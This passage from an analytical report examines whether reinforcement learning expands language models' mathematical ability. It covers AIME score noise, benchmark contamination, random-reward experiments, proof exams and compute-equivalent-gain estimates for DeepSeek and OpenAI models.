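Zhang and colleagues found that on problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found on standard benchmarks. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends ability when pretraining hasn't already covered the task well and the RL problems are just beyond what the model can reliably do. The model has little new to learn from easier problems and almost never earns a reward on much harder ones.

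The base model also needs some relevant knowledge before RL. In another experiment, the team tested whether a model could apply its arithmetic to a different kind of story. RL failed to transfer the skill when the new stories made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%. When they made up 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

The team also tried mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and RL in which the model continues to predict text, but on material closer to the RL problems. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Some apparent limits of RL may therefore be gaps in the base model's training that mid-training can fill with less compute.

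These models are tiny, and arithmetic with a known set of operations is much simpler than competition mathematics. But the experiment offers a good explanation of why other studies disagree. Qwen's base model was probably trained on plenty of competition mathematics but few BoxNet puzzles, and RL expanded its coverage much more clearly on BoxNet.

### How far RL can go on one base model

If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model's coverage limits what RL can achieve, but the models they tested were still well below that limit. Each of the six RL algorithms they compared left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. Qwen3-14B's base model solved 90% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, while its mathematics-trained version solved 33.5% in a single attempt. Better RL could close much of that gap before a developer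 needed a stronger base model or a teacher model.

That ceiling is only approximate, because lucky answers make it look too high, especially on AIME with 1,000 attempts. If Wen and colleagues are right, RL also increases the number of problems a model can solve with sound reasoning, so the number the base model answers correctly at least once is a poor guide to how far RL can improve it.

On the re-weighting account, the limit depends on the training problems as well as the base model. Training on a narrow set of problems may make a model more reliable on familiar problems while suppressing strategies it needs on other problems. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training raised its coverage on BoxNet from 51% to 67% but lowered its coverage on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, from 63.7% to 60.5%.

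Zhang and colleagues' results are the most encouraging for further RL. They suggest training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, then finding harder ones as it improves. Each round could bring new problems within reach, as long as pretraining has supplied the basic skills. Developers would then need a steady supply of suitable problems as well as more compute, and might do better to use some of that compute for mid-training.

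None of these studies tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, so it remains unknown how much of R1-Zero's 62-point gain came from ability the base model already had and how much RL added. To estimate this, someone would have to give V3-Base about 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem and check the reasoning as well as the answers.

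## Whether the gains hold on exams written after training

DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 41 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which students took after DeepSeek had released both models, the gap was 45 points in one evaluation and 53 in another, so the gain doesn't depend on problems the models might have memorised. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 also persists on new exams. The gains in many smaller RL experiments on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models look much less secure, because some of these models improved on old tests even when the rewards were random. In early 2025, R1 and other reasoning models scored close to zero on proofs, and the models that have since done well on them mostly have undisclosed base models.

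### How far chance can move a score

Chance affects an exam score in two ways, through the problems that happen to be on the exam and through the model's luck on each attempt. Suppose a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ and makes $K$ attempts at each of 30 problems. If the 30 problems are a random draw from all those the organisers might have set, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{30}\left[\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right].$$

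The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from the luck of the attempts. With one attempt per problem, they add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)/30$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. At a score of 50%, the standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points. At 80% it is about 7 points.

Extra attempts reduce only the second term, the noise between repeated runs. DeepSeek's 64 attempts per problem reduce that noise to at most about 1 point. But if a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, every run will give the same score, and the model's score on another exam of the same difficulty could still easily differ by 9 points.

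The 41-point gap between V3 and R1 is far too large for either kind of luck to explain. If the two models had taken separate exams, the standard error of the difference would be about 11.5 points. The gap is 3.5 times that, and chance would produce one that large about once in 2,000 tries. The models actually attempted the same problems, which normally makes a comparison more precise.

With 30 problems, a gap of about 3 points is a single problem. If one model solves three problems that another misses, and misses two that the other solves, it leads by 3.3 points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{5}/30$, or 7.5 points. R1's 79.8% and o1's 79.2% on AIME 2024 therefore don't show which model is better.

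In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models 20 times each to measure how much scores vary between runs. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is too high for AIME, because independent attempts at 30 problems can't give a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. It is more likely the difference between the highest and lowest scores. In their later results, which average ten runs per model, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 is never above 8.9 points.

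They also found that the same model's score could differ by up to 8 points between computing clusters, and they recommend at least ten runs on a test this small. Averages over fewer runs still vary noticeably. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scores 42.9%, 43.8% and 47.5% on AIME 2024 in three evaluations, each with eight attempts per problem. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* warns that most comparisons on AIME 2025 use only one attempt per problem.

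### Exams that came after the models

AIME 2024 was already public when DeepSeek collected V3-Base's pretraining text, which runs to July 2024. To limit contamination, DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten tokens or words with a test question or its solution. This filter removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek also took its mathematics questions for SFT and RL only from competitions held before 2023. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper acknowledges that the filter can't catch a paraphrased problem.

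V3 and R1 share a base model, so any problems that V3-Base had memorised were available to both. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for R1's higher scores, but RL might have made R1 better at recalling those problems. The comparison therefore needs an exam written after both models were trained.

DeepSeek ran its own test on an exam written after training. It reports scores out of 15 and links to AIME II, so it probably used only that exam. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers and V3 averaged 3.3, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 2.0 for GPT-4o. Students averaged 6.2, slightly more than on either 2024 exam, so the new exam wasn't unusually hard for people.

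In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) independently tested more than 50 models on new competitions, usually within hours or days of each one. Each model made four attempts per problem. Besides AIME, they used the February round of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder contest that also has checkable answers. The table lists their results beside the developers' AIME 2024 scores, using OpenAI's December 2024 figure for o1.

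| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| **Gain in points** | **41** | **45** | **28** |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| o1 | 79.2% | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| **Gain in points** | **70** | **70** | **43** |

V3 and R1 both did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, by 14 and 10 points. Many other models did too. Balunovic and colleagues used the scores of human contestants to adjust for difficulty and found that models often scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would predict, which they attribute to contamination. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher than predicted. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less well-known competition. R1's 79.8% on AIME 2024 may therefore overstate its ability, but V3's 39.2%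 probably does too, and the gap between them is no smaller on AIME 2025.

The gain in points was smaller on HMMT because the problems were harder for both models, but R1 still scored about three times as high as V3 on both 2025 contests.

Balunovic and colleagues give a 95% margin of about 8 points for each DeepSeek model on AIME 2025. Their formula treats all 120 answers as independent, which understates the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Even with the larger standard error from the formula above, the 45-point gap is almost four standard errors.

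Exams written after training can still contain problems similar to older ones. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research tool and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly easy ones, on sites such as Quora and Math Stack Exchange. Even if R1 had solved all eight from memory and V3 had recalled none, R1 would still have solved about 13 others, compared with V3's total of 7.5.

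o1 also improved on GPT-4o in all four subjects. On the AIME and HMMT problems together, GPT-4o solved 5% of the problems in algebra, none in combinatorics, 11% in geometry and 28% in number theory, while o1 solved between 59% and 75% in each subject.

o3 scored 89.2% on AIME 2025 and 77.5% on HMMT, but OpenAI released it about two months after both contests, so its results are a weaker test. Its lead over o1 on AIME is small enough to be chance. The 29-point lead on HMMT is not, which suggests that AIME was already becoming too easy to separate the best models.

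### Random rewards and contaminated tests

Many small RL experiments start from Qwen2.5 because its models are open and good at mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that these models saw widely used tests in their pretraining text, and that their results on benchmarks including MATH-500, AMC and AIME may therefore be unreliable.

One way to check whether a test problem was in a model's training data is to give the model the first 60% of the problem and ask it to continue. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. The opening of a problem rarely determines the exact wording of the rest, so Qwen's rate is strong evidence that many of these problems were in its training data.

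RL can raise a model's scores even with spurious rewards, which have no useful connection to whether an answer is correct. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse with spurious rewards, and the gains from these rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

It isn't obvious how random rewards could help at all, since they favour right and wrong solutions equally on average. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

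- **Clipping:** The clip in GRPO favours tokens that are already likely, so random updates could strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style that resembles computer code, and more of that may raise its score.
- **Contamination:** Training may help the model recall test problems it has already seen. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
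- **Model strength:** A strong enough model may benefit from random rewards whatever its family. On this view, the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal.

Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its RL training data isn't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But it notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination on MATH, because the training and validation problems are so similar.

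*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, with rewards decided by coin toss. After 500 steps, the two kinds of prompt had led to sharply different accuracy. The same contrast appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Apparently, an instruction can prompt useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce, without any new information about mathematics.

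The cause is unsettled, but under any of these explanations, a higher MATH-500 score is weak evidence that RL has taught a Qwen model to reason. Experiments need at least a random-reward control and a test newer than the model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues show how much a newer test can matter. They averaged ten runs per exam for a range of small models:

| Training | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
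|---|---|---|
| LIMR: RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% to 30.7% | 8.7% to 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero: RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% to 28.0% | 8.7% to 8.8% |
| Open Reasoner Zero: RL on Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% to 19.7% | 0.0% to 15.7% |
| DeepScaleR: RL on a 1.5B model distilled from R1 | 28.7% to 37.0% | 22.3% to 30.3% |
| OpenThinker2: SFT on Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% to 53.0% | 7.3% to 41.0% |

LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. The base model could also have seen the older exam, and RL could have made it better at using what it remembered. Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR improved about equally on both exams, so RL on small models can produce gains that carry over to the newer exam. The largest gain came from imitating a stronger model's solutions.

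The least reliable claims are that very little RL, or RL without correct answers, greatly improved a Qwen2.5 model's scores on MATH-500, AMC or AIME 2024. The same doubt applies to the DAPO model's absolute score, since the model started from a Qwen2.5 base. DeepSeek's small control experiment may have a similar problem, because it used the older Qwen2-Math-7B and tested it on AIME 2024.

Contamination could also distort comparisons that give a base model hundreds of attempts. A partly memorized answer may appear once in 1,000 attempts and make the base model look more capable than it is. This may be one reason Wen and colleagues saw a clearer advantage for RL on the 2025 exam.

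### From answers to proofs

AIME doesn't test whether a model can justify its answer. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the next stage for students who do well on AIME, mainly requires proofs. It has six problems, each worth 7 points. For students who take the AMC 12, qualification depends on their AMC score plus ten times their AIME score. DeepSeek calculated 131.3 for V3 and 256.7 for R1, so R1 would have passed the cutoff of 251.5, but only by about half an AIME problem.

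*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the 2025 USAMO problems within hours of their release in March. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two expert judges graded each solution. R1 averaged 2.0 points out of 42, Claude 3.7 averaged 1.5, and o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more compute, averaged 1.2. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven lowest-scoring models earned full marks.

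The most common faults were logical errors and unjustified steps. Models often checked a pattern in a few small cases and then asserted that it always held. They also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

Some errors seem to come from training on final answers. Many models put a final answer in a box, as RL had taught them to, even when a problem asked for a proof. On one problem, QwQ correctly found that the solutions were all the even numbers, but then reasoned that the answer had to be a single integer and boxed 2.

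The study by Petrov and colleagues shows that a model can gain a lot on AIME and still have almost no success on a proof exam. They tested only reasoning models, so RL may have improved proof writing to some degree. V3 might have scored even lower than R1.

Scores on the same problems soon rose, with o3 averaging 9.1 points and R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1, averaging 12.6. Both models came out after the exam, so their training data may have included discussions of the problems. R1-0528 did much worse on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that July, which was held after its release. It scored 2.9 out of 42, even though Balunovic and colleagues let each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best. The IMO problems may also have been harder. GPT-5 scored highest in that test, with 16.0 points, but a bronze medal required 19.

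Google DeepMind announced the same month that an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think had officially reached the gold-medal standard. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites this announcement and a paper claiming that the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro could also win gold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored only 13.3 points in the test by Balunovic and colleagues. If both results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are right, the way a team prompts a model and selects its proofs can greatly raise its score without further training.

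By spring 2026, the best models had nearly perfect scores on both final-answer and proof exams. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on MathArena, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solves 97% of the problems on AIME 2026 and on that year's February HMMT. It also scores 98% on USAMO 2026, where a panel of AI judges graded the proofs and people reviewed the grades. GPT-5.5 came out shortly after these contests, but GPT-5.4 had already reached 95% on the USAMO. On the 2025 Putnam, a proof contest for undergraduates, a DeepSeek system scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three contestants.

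Scores have also risen on research-level tests with checkable answers. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's mostly private collection of very difficult problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

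Reliability improved more slowly, at least until the spring. In one test in *Beyond Benchmarks*, models must try to prove false statements adapted from recent research papers. A model passes if it recognises the error or admits that it can't find a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, the next-best model 38%, and several others less than 20%.

### Which later gains share a base model

The gains on AIME 2025 and HMMT from V3 to R1 certainly come from training on a shared base, and those from GPT-4o to o1 very probably do. R1-0528 scored 89.2% on AIME 2025 and 76.7% on HMMT, 19 and 35 points above R1. Petrov and colleagues describe it as an update to R1, which suggests the same pretrained model, but they don't identify its base. Both exams had been public for months when DeepSeek released R1-0528.

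The link is weaker for o3, because OpenAI may have built it from GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini system that reached gold at the IMO have no public before-and-after pair with a confirmed common base. Their scores could reflect new pretraining, more RL, longer reasoning or better ways of choosing among solutions. The Putnam result is also harder to interpret because the MathArena team paired DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with a scaffold, a separate program that organises the model's work on a proof. The rise on the USAMO from about 5% for R1 to 98% for GPT-5.5 is therefore evidence of rapid progress in AI mathematics, but it can't show how much one pretrained model can improve with further training.

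## What the jumps do to curves of exam score against training compute

On a plot of AIME 2024 score against training compute, DeepSeek-R1 lies almost directly above DeepSeek-V3. Both came from the same pretraining run of about $3.29 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the RL behind R1 added only about 0.5% to that. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores of 39.2% for V3 and 79.8% for R1. A curve of score against compute could pass through both points only if it rose at a rate of well over 10,000 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A curve passing midway between them, at about 60%, would miss each by about 20 points.

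Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an even harder case because its scores with thinking on and off share the same training compute. A curve of score against training compute can't fit both, even with an exact count of that compute.

One way to account for the jump is to keep the old curve and express the gain as a multiple of pretraining compute. Another is to change what the horizontal axis measures.

### Turning a jump into compute

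*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to measure how much a method applied after training improves a model. Epoch AI found that some of these methods improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. Methods applied after pretraining were therefore already producing large, cheap gains before o1.

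In 2025, Epoch AI applied the same measure to reasoning models. It fitted a sigmoid curve to scores against pretraining compute for one model family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model in that family would need to match a reasoning model's score, such as o1's. It then divided that estimate by the pretraining compute of the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart, which for o1 is GPT-4o.

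The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If the log-odds of solving a problem, $\ell(S) = \ln\frac{S}{1-S}$, rise by $b$ units for each tenfold increase in compute, then

$$\log_{10}\text{CEG} = \frac{\ell(S_{\text{reasoning}}) - \ell(S_{\text{curve}})}{b},$$

where $S_{\text{curve}}$ is the curve's score at the ordinary model's compute. The ordinary model's actual score may be different. If GPT-4o did better than the curve predicts for its compute, the estimate would credit reasoning training with part of GPT-4o's own advantage. With $b = 1.8$, a model half a unit above its curve would nearly double the CEG.

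On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, o1 had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 relative to GPT-4o. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for the hardest problems in MATH and for its mock AIME, and also for the Claude models. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks this gain is plausibly bigger than the one from the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, at least on these tests.

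The mock AIME should be the best guide to AIME itself. Epoch AI rates its problems harder than the top level of MATH but easier than FrontierMath. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models had a higher CEG on the mock AIME than on MATH, but the Claude models had a lower one. Epoch AI had no mock AIME score for o1 at its high setting.

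The spread is even wider across other tests. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark for which it had scores. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, or a CEG of about 1, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. A single correction factor for reasoning training would therefore be too large for some tests and too small for others.

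### The calculation for V3 and R1

V3's 39.2% corresponds to log-odds of −0.44 and R1's 79.8% to +1.37, a rise of 1.81 units. If ten times more pretraining adds 1.8 units, the gain is equal to a tenfold increase in compute. If it adds only 0.9 units, the gain is equal to a hundredfold increase. The table does the same for other comparisons, using three possible slopes:

| Comparison | Rise in log-odds | CEG if $b = 3.6$ | CEG if $b = 1.8$ | CEG if $b = 0.9$ |
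|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 to R1, AIME 2024 | 1.81 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| V3 to R1, AIME 2025 | 1.95 | 3 | 12 | 150 |
| V3-Base to R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 2.95 | 7 | 43 | 1,900 |
| GPT-4o to o1, AIME 2024 | 3.34 | 8 | 72 | 5,200 |

Halving the slope of the curve of exam score against training compute squares the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The choice of exam has much less effect. Switching from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 raises the middle estimate of R1's CEG only from 10 to 12.

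Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of the slope. GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on AIME 2024 and GPT-4o scored 9.3%, a difference of 1.73 log-odds units. OpenAI hasn't published either model's training compute, so the estimate depends on an assumed ratio. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, the slope is about 1.7 log-odds units per tenfold increase in compute. It is 3.6 if GPT-4.5 used three times as much and 1.2 if it used thirty times as much. GPT-4.5 may also have had better data and training methods, in which case these slopes overstate the effect of compute alone.

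The shape of the curve is a separate source of error. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a power law for the logarithm of accuracy instead of a sigmoid:

$$-\ln S = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

This also produces an S-shape and can fit the same data. Suppose a family of models scores 9.6% with a tenth of V3's compute and 39.2% with all of it. A sigmoid through those two points reaches R1's score at 10 times V3's compute, but the power law reaches it at 36 times. The estimated CEG can therefore differ by a factor of more than three between two reasonable curves that both fit the known models.

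*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds a constant to the formula to account for errors that no amount of compute removes. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the formula matched the trend reasonably well. A version that treats model size and the amount of training text as separate inputs fitted better overall, but still had a comparatively large error for the model with the most compute. A CEG depends on that end of the curve, because the reasoning model's score is usually higher than that of the largest ordinary model.

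### Objections to the estimates

A CEG includes the benefit of longer answers, but for R1 that benefit can be estimated and removed. In Vals AI's runs, R1 wrote 2.7 times as many tokens as V3 and scored 2.02 log-odds units higher. Ord finds that o1's gain from inference compute is common among reasoning models, and it works out at about 1.39 units per tenfold increase. At that rate, R1's extra tokens account for 0.59 of the 2.02 units. With $b = 1.8$, subtracting those 0.59 units lowers the CEG from 13 to 6. This correction is only approximate, because V3 hadn't had the training that makes extra tokens so useful.

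The shortage of models is harder to fix. Epoch AI declined to calculate a CEG for DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok because it had too few data points to fit a good curve. It had no compute estimates for Gemini, and Llama had no clear reasoning model. DeepSeek was also difficult to assess because V3's training included distillation from an early R1, and R1's included supervised fine-tuning, which might not count as reasoning training. The calculation above is possible with so little data only because it assumes a slope.

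Even a family with many models may give a misleading slope. Later models usually benefit from better algorithms as well as more compute, so scores rise faster than they would from compute alone. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gain from reasoning could therefore be too low. If better algorithms produced half of an apparent slope of 1.8, the slope for compute alone would be 0.9, and R1's CEG would be 100 instead of 10.

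The larger pretraining run may also be impossible. If a developer scaled parameters and training text in equal proportion, ten times V3's compute would require about 47 trillion tokens, and a hundred times would require 148 trillion. Synthetic text could fill part of the gap, but Epoch AI expects this to change how scores grow with compute. A developer might be able to build the model implied by a CEG of 10, but almost certainly not the one implied by a CEG of 1,900.

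Finally, the definition compares targeted training with general training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* assumes that the extra compute goes into more of the usual pretraining text, not into data for a particular task. Ten times more pretraining might raise an AIME score further if the added text were mathematics instead of web pages, and R1's gain would look smaller by that comparison.

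### Changing the horizontal axis

A different axis avoids having to imagine a larger pretraining run. V3 and R1 are closer together on some axes than on others:

| Axis | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | $3.29 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $3.29 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Pretraining and RL compute | $3.29 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | about $3.31 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Inference compute per AIME problem | about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP | about $7.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP |
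| Release date | 26 December 2024 | 20 January 2025 |

The inference figures use Vals AI's token counts and the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

The simplest change is to add RL compute to training compute, but this hardly moves R1 along the compute axis. The next table shows how much V3's score would rise on a curve with $b = 1.8$ if RL compute counted the same as pretraining compute. The actual rise was 41 points.

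| RL as a share of pretraining | Predicted rise from 39.2% |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (R1, in FLOP) | 0.1 points |
| 5.5% (R1, in GPU-hours) | 1 point |
| 20% (Epoch AI's early estimate for R1) | 3 points |
| 100% | 13 points |

Total compute becomes a more useful horizontal axis as RL grows, because leaving out an RL run as large as pretraining would understate the training budget by half. Epoch AI argues that post-training has grown so fast that tripling it will soon be much like tripling the whole budget. But plotting total compute counts a FLOP of RL the same as a FLOP of pretraining, which can produce curves where scores fall as compute rises. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is much stronger.

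Researchers can avoid this by treating pretraining and RL as separate inputs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does so for models trained on chess, with a joint law fitted to 36 runs. The law represents pretraining by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts held-out data. Models with a lower loss almost always began RL with a higher reward (the rank correlation was −0.92). Such a law can estimate the best way to split a given compute budget between the two stages. A curve of the best achievable score against total compute would then have a clear meaning, but no such law seems to be public for AIME.

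*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a separate curve to each family of models trained in the same way and differing only in scale. Its families of finished models come from Qwen and Gemma and have five or six members each. For these, it measures scale in parameters rather than FLOP. To get more data from so few models, it gives them hints of varying strength on AIME 2025 and 2026 problems. Strengthening the hint has much the same effect as using a larger model, so accuracy starts to rise at smaller model sizes.

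The curves for ordinary and reasoning models probably aren't parallel, because DeepSeek's RL raised the score of V3-Base far more than that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The horizontal distance between the curves is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If reasoning training helps strong base models more, a CEG measured at one model size won't hold at another.

The division between ordinary and reasoning models is also imprecise, because V3 doesn't fit cleanly on the ordinary curve and reasoning models differ enormously in how much RL they have had. For models with a lot of RL, it is more precise to fix the base model and plot its score against RL compute alone, as Khatri and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues did. A developer can use this plot to help decide whether to extend an RL run, but not to predict how a different base model would respond.

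Inference compute can be plotted on a second axis, and it is the only difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two scores. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plots the accuracy of 19 models against the average FLOP they use per question. Accuracy first rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, then levels off. On easier tests such as GSM8K and MATH-500, it levels off below $10^{16}$ FLOP per question, while on AIME 2025 it climbs more steeply.

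Ord argues for this axis on the basis of cost. He estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models, but needed about 30 times as much inference compute, a recurring cost, for most of their headline results. In his plot of mock AIME score against tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls only slightly below the trend line for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so longer answers would account for most of the jump between the two models.

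The DeepSeek and OpenAI models fit this picture less well. By the calculation above, extra tokens account for less than a third of R1's lead over V3 and almost none of o3's lead over GPT-4.1. A plot with pretraining on one axis and inference on another would still leave a large gap that comes from training. But it would separate two very different ways of getting a higher score, which matters more if Ord is right that most future gains from reasoning will need longer answers.

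Plotting scores against release date requires no compute figures, which the leading companies now rarely publish. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3, equal to about 13 months of progress at the non-reasoning rate, though DeepSeek released it only 25 days after V3. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is about 13 points, or more than two years of progress at the same rate.

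A date axis can't separate the causes of progress. In another analysis of the index, Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 and linked this loosely to reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these models five months later, so the timing alone can't establish the cause. A date trend also gives little warning of a change in the growth of compute, such as the slowdown Epoch AI expected once RL caught up with the largest training runs.

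If such a slowdown has begun, it isn't visible in the index. The best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. New pretraining, longer answers or better methods may have made up for slower growth in RL, but the index doesn't separate their effects.

### What a forecaster would have expected before o1

Suppose a forecaster in the summer of 2024 wanted to predict AIME scores from training compute. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May, scored 9.3%, and compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. The forecast depends on the slope of the curve:

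| Slope $b$ | Reaches the average student (38%) | Reaches o1's score (74.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | early 2025 | late 2025 |
| 1.8 | early 2026 | mid-2027 |
| 0.9 | late 2027 | mid-2030 |
| **What happened** | **September 2024** | **September 2024** |

OpenAI reported 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1 on the same day, four months after it released GPT-4o. Even the steepest curve did not reach o1's score until more than a year after that day.

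The steepest curve would, however, have predicted the scores of ordinary chat models well. DeepSeek-V3 reached 39.2% in December 2024, and GPT-4.5 reached 36.7% in February 2025. These scores suggest that the forecast's main error would have been to assume that developers would keep training models in the same way. They don't prove that the slope was right, because V3 had learned from a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 may have had more than a typical year's growth in compute.

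A careful forecaster could have allowed for a new post-training method, because Epoch AI had estimated in 2023 that such methods could match the effect of 5 to 20 times more training compute. With $b = 1.8$, a gain of that size would have raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to between 27% and 52%. o1-preview's score falls within that range, but o1's is well above it.

Extrapolating scores by date instead of training compute would also have failed to predict the jump. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best ECI score, 130.0. At 6 points a year, the best score would have reached o1's 142.7 in mid-2026, but OpenAI released the finished o1 in December 2024.

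Once o1 existed, OpenAI's RL chart was a much better guide to o3's score. Scores on it rose about 16.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in RL compute. Adding that to the last score on the chart, about 66%, gives 83% for a model with ten times as much RL, while adding it to o1's published 74.4% gives 91%. On OpenAI's later chart, o3 had ten times o1's RL compute and scored about 88%. Ord notes that this chart used a different version of the AIME test, so the match is only approximate. A forecaster would also have had to guess that OpenAI would increase its RL compute tenfold within months.

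Forecasts based on pretraining compute therefore work best as estimates of what current methods will achieve. They are a poor guide to how much ability a new method might get from an existing model. A forecaster could estimate this by running a small version of the new training on such a model, though DeepSeek's early failures with smaller models show that a small trial can give a false negative.

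### How quickly models crossed the human range

On the log-odds scale, the range of human ability on AIME is fairly narrow. The average student scores 38% and only a few per cent of students reach 80%, a gap of about 1.9 log-odds units, although the two figures come from different years' exams. With $b = 1.8$, a model needs about eleven times as much pretraining compute to go from the average to the top few per cent, which takes a little under two years if compute grows fourfold a year.

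A CEG of about 10 is therefore enough to take a model across most of that range in one step, as happened between V3 and R1. The same difference in score can take people years of practice, but on the curve it corresponds to a modest increase in compute.

*DeepSeek-R1* plots R1-Zero's score rising from 15.6% to 77.9% in a single training run of just over eight days. The plot also marks the average human score, which the model passed after making little more than a third of its total gain. With $b = 1.8$, the same rise from pretraining alone would take 43 times as much compute, or about 2.7 years of fourfold annual growth. With $b = 0.9$, it would take more than five years.

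The eight days exclude the time DeepSeek needed to develop the method. The base model may also have started closer to the human average than 15.6% suggests, if it presented some of its answers badly.

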